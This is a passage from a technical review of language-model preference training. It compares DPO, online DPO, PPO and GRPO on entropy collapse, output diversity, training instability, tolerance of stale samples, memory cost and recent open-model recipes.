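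If the reference moves, the target moves with it, even under Bradley-Terry preferences. If preferences form a cycle, DPO's best fit also depends on how often each pair is sampled, so the policy affects its own target through the samples. Fixing the reference may then not be enough to keep the target fixed. With $\alpha = 0$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, exact rounds of DPO oscillate if each response in the cycle beats the next just 54.3% of the time.

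That figure overstates the risk, because an exact round trains to the optimum on samples from the old policy and so overshoots. If the trainer instead makes very small updates on fresh pairs and keeps the reference fixed, the expected update near the balanced policy has a rotating part, proportional to $a$, and a restoring part, proportional to $\beta$. The policy then spirals inward at any positive $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $a = 0.3$, each full turn shrinks the swing to about 40% of its previous size. Refreshing the reference at every update removes the restoring part, so the policy keeps circling.

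The paper's experiments used tables of win probabilities rather than a language model. The researchers took prompts with four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each response on five attributes such as correctness and verbosity. For every pair of responses, they picked one attribute at random and converted the difference in ratings into a win probability. They then ran the update rule on the resulting four-by-four tables for up to 3,000 rounds.

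With IPO, stronger updates and closer reference tracking produced larger swings on cyclic tables and lower entropy on transitive ones, as predicted. With DPO, swing size depended mainly on update strength and sampling share, and very little on reference tracking.

Cycles were also rare, occurring for only 1.6% of prompts, even though picking a separate attribute for each pair makes them more likely than ranking all four responses by one standard. Of 7,497 tables, 118 were cyclic and 4,924 were strongly transitive, and the analysis left out the rest. A single reward model that scores each response cannot produce cycles, but a judge that compares pairs directly can. Gradual collapse is probably the more common risk for most preference training.

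### Entropy in online DPO and GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues tracked token entropy while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On mathematics, entropy fell substantially under semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO, even though average response length stayed stable. It did not fall under offline DPO, but that result is not comparable because they measured entropy on the responses in the training batches. In the offline run, the starting model wrote all of these responses, so the measurement could miss a fall in the entropy of the text that the trained policy would write.

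The moving reference in the semi-online and online DPO runs cannot fully explain the fall in entropy, because entropy also fell under GRPO, whose reference stayed fixed. But GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference was very weak. At $\beta = 0.001$, it reduces the reward by only 0.1 units when a response becomes $e^{100}$ times as likely as it was under the reference.

Entropy fell less on chat prompts. In a separate comparison of online DPO with a fixed reference on both tasks, collapse was again more likely in mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that a reward model's graded scores may preserve more entropy than the all-or-nothing reward for a correct answer.

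Gradient updates can favour the more probable of two correct solutions even when an all-or-nothing reward scores them equally. Suppose a policy gives two correct solutions, A and B, probabilities of 40% and 20%, and a wrong one 40%. If the policy can adjust each solution's logit separately, the policy gradient raises A's logit twice as fast as B's, because A appears in twice as many samples. With no KL penalty, A's share of the correct solutions grows from 67% to 81% by the time accuracy reaches 95%, and to 92% at an accuracy of 99.5%. The exact solution of the shared objective would keep A's share at 67%.

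Online DPO behaves the same way in this example. With random correct-versus-incorrect pairs and a reference refreshed at every update, its expected step changes the three logits in the same proportions as the policy gradient does. This may partly explain why entropy fell under both DPO and GRPO, although a real network also shares parameters between responses.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried to stop entropy from falling by adding an entropy bonus to the DPO loss, with weights from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and several intervals between synchronisations. None of these settings reliably kept entropy stable throughout training, and they left the problem for future work. Their other changes to the loss, such as training on all correct-versus-incorrect pairs or combining that loss with GRPO's, did not help keep entropy stable either.

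One difficulty is that an entropy bonus rewards randomness of every kind. If the bonus applies to whole responses with weight $\tau$, the optimum of the shared objective becomes

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\beta/(\beta+\tau)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta+\tau}\Big).$$

The bonus flattens both the reference distribution and the effect of the reward. With $\tau = \beta$, a garbled response that is 10,000 times less likely than a fluent one under the reference becomes only 100 times less likely, before accounting for any difference in reward. A fixed reference preserves variety more selectively, but in these mathematics runs it caused response length to collapse.

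### Differences between sampled answers

Token entropy does not measure whether the remaining answers differ usefully, so some researchers compare the text directly. The usual historical reference is a 2023 study by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues on how RLHF affects generalisation and diversity. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues cite it for the observation that extra samples become near-duplicates after training. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) listed low output entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models.

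*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, using methods including PPO and DPO, and measured the diversity of its summaries of news articles. The table shows the results without any training on news. Higher values mean more diversity.

| Training | Sentence structure | Meaning | Logical content |
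|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| DPO | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| PPO | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| GRPO | 0.68 | 0.35 | 1.08 |

PPO, DPO and GRPO all reduced variety in sentence structure and meaning. PPO reduced both the most but left variety in logical content almost unchanged, while DPO reduced variety in logical content more than the others. GRPO kept considerably more variety in meaning than PPO, so a result for one does not carry over to the other.

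Even this ranking depends on the rest of the training. When the study added supervised fine-tuning on news summaries, diversity of meaning was between 0.30 and 0.31 for every method. When it used machine-generated labels for the news articles instead, PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25, but DPO and supervised fine-tuning scored 0.07. The choice of adaptation data affected diversity at least as much as the choice between PPO and DPO did. As with reward, a fair ranking would also have to compare the methods at equal KL.

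Counting only good answers can reverse the apparent loss of diversity. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures differences in meaning among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models scored higher than models without such training because more of their outputs were valid. However, their high-quality outputs contained more duplicates in meaning. For example, if a base model gives 20 valid answers out of 100 with 15 distinct meanings, and a tuned model gives 90 with 30, the tuned model produces twice as many distinct valid answers, but a far larger share of its valid answers are duplicates.

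Changing which responses form a pair can preserve some of this variety without an entropy bonus. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes DivPO, which uses an unusual good response as the chosen one and a common poor response as the rejected one. In 16 stories written for the same title, an ordinary DPO model used a narrow vocabulary dominated by "witness", "global" and "perspective". The DivPO model used almost twice as many different words in its 16 stories.

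The gain depended on how DivPO defined "unusual". The number of different words rose from the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by 35.1% when the criterion was a response's probability under the model, by 15.7% when it was word frequency, and by 2% when a language model judged diversity. Quality also rose in all three cases. Since different words can express the same idea, these figures show more variety in vocabulary but not necessarily in content.

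Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues target useful differences more directly. Their method has the policy write three answers in a single response, draws many random weightings of the reward's components, and scores the set by its best answer under each weighting. Three copies of one answer therefore earn less than three answers with different strengths. When the weighting stayed fixed, the diversity of the answers' rewards stopped growing early in training, even when the policy wrote several answers. With random weightings, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more programming problems over repeated attempts than one trained with GRPO using the same amount of computation.

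## Training instability, tuning and cost

A policy loses variety gradually over many rounds, but a training run can also break down within a few hundred updates. PPO is vulnerable to errors in its advantage estimates, and online DPO is vulnerable to sudden divergence and drifting response lengths. Generating responses also takes up much of the training time in both methods. Reducing that time usually means training on older samples, which has its own risks.

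### Value errors and small batches in PPO

Any error in the value model's prediction passes directly into the advantage. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. If 4% of programs pass, the average reward is 0.4. If the value model always predicts 3 instead, correct programs have an advantage of +7 and incorrect ones −3, so the update lowers the probability of nearly every program the policy wrote. Because the error is the same for every program, its effect averages out over many samples, but some remains as noise in a small batch.

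Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation. In the example, this turns +7 and −3 into +4.9 and −0.2, the values that an accurate prediction of 0.4 would have given. Normalisation can't remove errors that differ between responses. If a batch contains no correct program, the advantages consist almost entirely of those errors, and the division scales them up to full size. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time produces no correct program in 53% of batches of 64, but in fewer than 1% of batches of 512.

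Xu and colleagues started with basic PPO and a batch size of 64, then added three changes one after another. The table shows the share of problems that CodeLlama-34B solved within five attempts on APPS and within 1,000 attempts on CodeContests.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
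| Baseline PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving-average reference | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Baseline PPO more than halved the score on introductory problems. Normalisation only restored it to about the starting model's level, and large batches then raised it above that. On dialogue, the same three changes raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, so careful tuning seems to matter most when successes are rare. The changes were cumulative, so the table does not show the effect of each one alone.

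On CodeContests, baseline PPO raised the share of problems solved in ten attempts from 0.9% to 4.3%, but the share solved in 1,000 attempts fell. This suggests a loss of variety in the model's solutions as well as noisy updates.

A moving-average reference follows the policy slowly instead of staying at the starting checkpoint. Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps because the policy changes quickly on hard tasks, and a fixed reference may hold it too close to its starting point. If that is the only reason, a fixed reference with a smaller β should work about as well, but their ablation does not test this.

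In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) report that the value model barely learned when they used PPO to train Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, to write less socially biased text. The value model's loss fell only from 0.2507 to 0.2134. The standard deviation of the rewards averaged 0.143, a variance of about 0.02. If the loss is on the same scale, always predicting the average reward would have given a loss roughly ten times lower, although KL penalties may account for part of the difference.

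Reddy and colleagues found that GRPO, which has no value model, performed best on all of their bias benchmarks, ahead of PPO and offline IPO. Its rewards had less than half the spread of PPO's, which they interpret as stability. But the spread also narrows when a policy's answers grow more alike, so this is weak evidence on its own.

### Sudden divergence in online DPO

Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge without warning. Increasing epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, made this less common. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus epsilon. For a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$, an epsilon of $10^{-8}$ gives a step of 99% of the learning rate, while an epsilon of $10^{-4}$ gives a step of 1%. With a very small epsilon, Adam therefore takes nearly full steps even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise.

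Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the divergence. The explanation fits DPO with a fixed reference, where the gradient weight shrinks to 0.7% at a margin of 5, but it fits less well when the reference moves at every update, because the weight then stays at one half. The larger epsilon also slowed learning, but they say a higher learning rate or a looser gradient clip can offset this.

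Semi-online DPO with 100 updates between synchronisations worked on mathematics but was too unstable on chat prompts. The two tasks had different settings, so the prompts may not be the cause:

| Setting | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Adam epsilon | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Gradient clipping threshold | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Batch size | 64 | 32 |
| Reference | refreshed with the generator | fixed |

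The smaller $\beta$ is a plausible cause. A margin of 2 requires the log-odds between two responses to change by 20 at $\beta = 0.1$, but by 200 at $\beta = 0.01$. The chat policy could therefore move much further from its generator in 100 updates. The small epsilon may have made this worse.

### Length collapse and the reference

On mathematics, online DPO with a fixed reference could collapse into very short responses, and the validation reward fell. Faster training increased the risk. Early in the collapsed run, short responses were more often correct than long ones, so the chosen responses tended to be short and the policy learned to shorten its responses too much. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that the length distribution contributed, because it had one peak at very short responses and another at very long ones. With a refreshed reference, responses gradually grew longer instead.

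That hypothesis does not explain why the reference matters. A fixed reference may matter because it makes the margin depend on length, but nobody has tested this. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the policy's typical tokens by 0.02 each. The log-probability of a 200-token response is then 4 higher under the policy than under the reference, and that of an 800-token response is 16 higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the short response has a margin of −1.2 over the long one. The pair's gradient weight is 0.77 if the short response is correct and 0.23 if the long one is, so short winners get over three times as much weight.

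Refreshing the reference at every update sets the margin to zero and removes this bias. A smaller β nearly removes it too, since the weights at $\beta = 0.01$ are 0.53 and 0.47. This would explain why responses did not collapse in the chat runs, even though their reference was also fixed.

Refreshing the reference speeds up the concentration of probability described in the previous section, so a fixed reference with a small β may be a reasonable compromise. Lanchantin and colleagues used that combination when they trained on mathematics and chat together, and kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics. But the chat prompts in each batch may have helped to prevent a collapse.

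Dividing a loss by response length gives long responses smaller gradients per token, which may favour short ones. Lanchantin and colleagues found GRPO less stable with this normalisation and saw a similar trend when they added a length-normalised likelihood term to DPO.

### Training on stale samples

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared how well PPO, RLOO and online DPO tolerate old samples. They trained Pythia-410M to summarise Reddit posts and judged quality with a larger gold reward model. They generated $N$ batches at a time from the policy, then updated it once on each, so the last batch was $N-1$ updates old when it was used. Every run had 256 updates on batches of 512.

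PPO performed better than RLOO and Online DPO at $N = 1$, and raising $N$ to 2 made little difference to it. As $N$ grew further, PPO and RLOO deteriorated sharply. Online DPO kept much more of its performance, and at $N = 64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. Staleness slowed PPO's progress along its curve of win rate against KL but did not change the curve itself.

Online DPO trained on two responses per prompt, while PPO and RLOO used one. To test whether this explained why DPO tolerated old samples better, Noukhovitch and colleagues also fine-tuned the policy on the better of two samples. This method's performance fell when the samples were old, so they suggest that the contrastive loss explains DPO's tolerance. DPO's expected update, derived earlier, supports this explanation, because old samples do not change DPO's target for a pair. The experiment alone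 cannot establish it, since supervised fine-tuning differs from DPO in other ways.

Larger policies tolerated old samples better. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained with online DPO came close to the best result even at $N = 64$. A larger reward model reduced over-optimisation but did not improve this tolerance.

For GRPO, the learning rate matters as much as the age of the samples. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two small Llama models on mathematics with several learning rates and synchronisation intervals. Runs stayed stable when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, for example, runs were stable with an interval of 16 updates but collapsed with 32.

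The runs that collapsed did so after 32 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and after 320 at $10^{-7}$, regardless of the synchronisation interval. These times are approximate because Song and colleagues could only identify the synchronisation at which a run collapsed. Still, a lower learning rate can simply delay a collapse, and a run that improves for 200 updates may not be stable.

DPO may tolerate a much larger product of interval and learning rate than GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues trained semi-online DPO on mathematics with an interval of 100 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a product about 31 times the smallest at which GRPO collapsed. But their large Adam epsilon makes each step smaller, so the comparison probably exaggerates DPO's advantage.

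GRPO corrects for old samples by weighting them with probability ratios, which can become very uneven. If one of 64 responses has a weight of 20 and the others have 0.5, the effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares) is only 6.4. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a falling effective sample size reliably predicts noisier updates in GRPO and REINFORCE. Their method lowers the learning rate when this happens, and training remained stable on samples 128 steps old.

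Standard PPO uses a single ratio both to correct for old samples and to limit the size of an update. With old samples, the ratio may be outside the clipping range before the update begins. Decoupled PPO separates these two uses by measuring the size of the update from a more recent "proximal" policy. Li, Wu and Shen point out in *A-3PO* that this takes an extra forward pass at every step. Their method avoids that pass by approximating the proximal policy.

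Online DPO tolerated old samples best of the three methods in the 2024 comparison, but newer methods designed for such samples have narrowed or reversed that advantage. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* reports better performance than online DPO and a GRPO variant, with speed-ups of four times or more.

### Warning signs during a run

Training reward is a poor alarm, since it often rises until just before a collapse. The table lists more specific symptoms.

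| Method | Symptom | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Value loss stays above the variance of the returns | The value model is worse than a constant guess |
| PPO | Average advantage is far from zero before normalisation | The value model has a shared error |
| PPO, GRPO | More clipped tokens, or a smaller effective sample size | The samples are too old or the steps too large |
| GRPO | Successive gradients start to point the same way | A collapse may be close |
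| GRPO, online DPO | More prompts with all responses right or all wrong | Few prompts still provide a signal |
| Online DPO | Chosen responses are consistently shorter than rejected ones | Length collapse may follow |
| Online DPO | Chosen responses are consistently longer | The reward model may favour length |
| Online DPO | Tiny gradients, then a jump in the loss | Adam may be amplifying noise |
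| Online DPO | Earlier chosen responses lose probability | Likelihood displacement |
| All | Entropy falls while accuracy over many attempts stalls | The policy is losing useful variety |
| All | KL rises while an outside quality measure falls | Over-optimisation of the reward model |

Two of these signals are easy to misread. If the reference model changes during training, the right baseline for KL is the starting checkpoint, not the current reference. The similarity between successive gradients is a late warning. In Song and colleagues' runs near the stability boundary, it fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only around the time of the collapse.

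### Memory

A trained model takes far more memory than a frozen one, because the optimiser stores gradients and running averages for every parameter. With Adam and ordinary mixed-precision training, a trained parameter needs about 16 bytes and a frozen one about 2. The table applies these figures to models of 8 billion parameters. It leaves out activations and the generator's copy of the policy, which adds 16 GB for every method except offline DPO.

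| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory | Responses per prompt in an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | policy | reference | 144 GB | 2 |
| Online DPO | policy | reference, reward model | 160 GB | 2 |
| GRPO | policy | reference, reward model | 160 GB | the whole group, often 8 |
| PPO | policy, value model | reference, reward model | 288 GB | 1 or more |

The value model accounts for nearly all of PPO's extra memory. On tasks with checkable answers, none of these methods needs a reward model. Many GRPO runs also omit the KL penalty, so they don't need a reference model either and only keep the policy in memory.

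Offline DPO can also drop the reference model from memory by computing its log-probabilities before training. *Tulu 3* (2024) did this for a 70-billion-parameter model and used separate forward passes for the chosen and rejected responses, which lowered peak memory further. Online DPO can't compute the reference log-probabilities in advance because its responses are generated during training.

Online DPO often generates as many responses as GRPO, but it computes gradients for only two of them. This saves memory and computation during the update but not during generation, so the saving matters less when responses are long.

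### Waiting for responses

Lanchantin and colleagues, whose responses had at most 2,048 tokens, used 32 GPUs for training and eight for generation. When models reason at length, generation needs more hardware than training. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, responses during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter run used eight machines for training and 20 for generation, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting.

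Uneven response lengths are one source of wasted generation capacity. If every slot in a batch must wait for the longest response, up to 54% of capacity sits idle when responses average 14,628 tokens and the longest is about 32,000. Starting a new response as soon as another finishes avoids this. In *Olmo 3*, that change and better threading raised throughput from 881 to 1,358 tokens per second, and loading new weights without stopping generation raised it to 2,949. However, loading weights during generation means that different parts of one response can come from different versions of the policy.

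Asynchronous training goes further by generating the next batch while the trainer updates on the last one. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this using online DPO, with samples one step old. For a chatbot based on Llama-3.1-8B, compute time fell by 38% and the win rate against human-written answers stayed at 57.2%. On school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, time fell from 218 to 129 minutes, and accuracy was 52.6%, against 52.2% for synchronous training. (The paper calls these runs 38% and 68% faster, but the second figure measures speed instead of time. The time saved was 41%.)

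Generation and training rarely take equally long, so some hardware stays idle even when they run in parallel. When training was slower, Noukhovitch and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. This roughly doubled the score gap between the paired responses, and the policy reached the same win rate in about half the time. When generation was slower, they made several updates on each batch, which raised the win rate for a given number of samples in the two smaller models. Both changes increased KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, so part of the extra speed came from letting the policy move further from it.

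Asynchronous GRPO can save time in the same way. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* reports that its modified GRPO cut the trainer's idle time from 24.2% to 0.6% and shortened a run from 22.3 to 17.4 hours, at comparable accuracy.

### What recent open models use

*Olmo 3* trains its reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on a fixed dataset, then reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model generated every chosen response in the DPO pairs and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model generated every rejected one, so neither came from the policy being trained.

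The stated reason for using preference pairs is that imitation had stopped working. Further fine-tuning on the larger model's responses lowered a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, but DPO on the same responses, paired with the small model's, raised it to 72.9. Huang and Goyal had found that always preferring responses from the stronger of two models could do harm. The better result here may be due to the very large gap in ability between the two models.

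The researchers also tested whether the DPO stage was worth keeping. The starting model, with 7 billion parameters, had an average score of 70.1. DPO alone raised this to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run. Although DPO lowered entropy, the model solved more competition problems over repeated attempts, so it was also a better starting point for further exploration.

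The table shows how the two stages differ for the 32-billion-parameter model, with scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition; IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions; and AlpacaEval 2.

| Stage | AIME 2025 | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| DPO | 70.7 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| GRPO variant, 750 steps | 72.5 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
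| GRPO variant, 2,300 steps | 78.1 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

DPO improved chat the most, while reinforcement learning improved tasks with checkable answers. By 2,300 steps, the chat score had fallen back to its level before DPO, even though training still included rewards from a language model for good chat responses.

The GRPO variant has no KL penalty, because the researchers wanted to allow larger changes to the policy and found that removing the penalty caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. It also does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, because doing so would give extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard. When a group's rewards are all equal, the system samples another prompt to keep the batch full.

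The generation and training software can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and *Olmo 3* corrects for this with a capped ratio. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another asynchronous GRPO variant that has a separate correction for this mismatch and uses samples at most two training steps old. DPO's loss contains no probabilities from the generator, so the mismatch can affect only which responses it trains on.

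Other recipes omit reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* notes that SmolLM3, another open reasoning model, used supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and that OpenThoughts3 used only supervised fine-tuning. PPO has become less common in post-training recipes, although *Tulu 3* found that it could nearly match DPO's average score. Neither *Olmo 3* nor *Mellum2 Technical Report* uses online DPO or PPO with a value model for its reinforcement learning stage.
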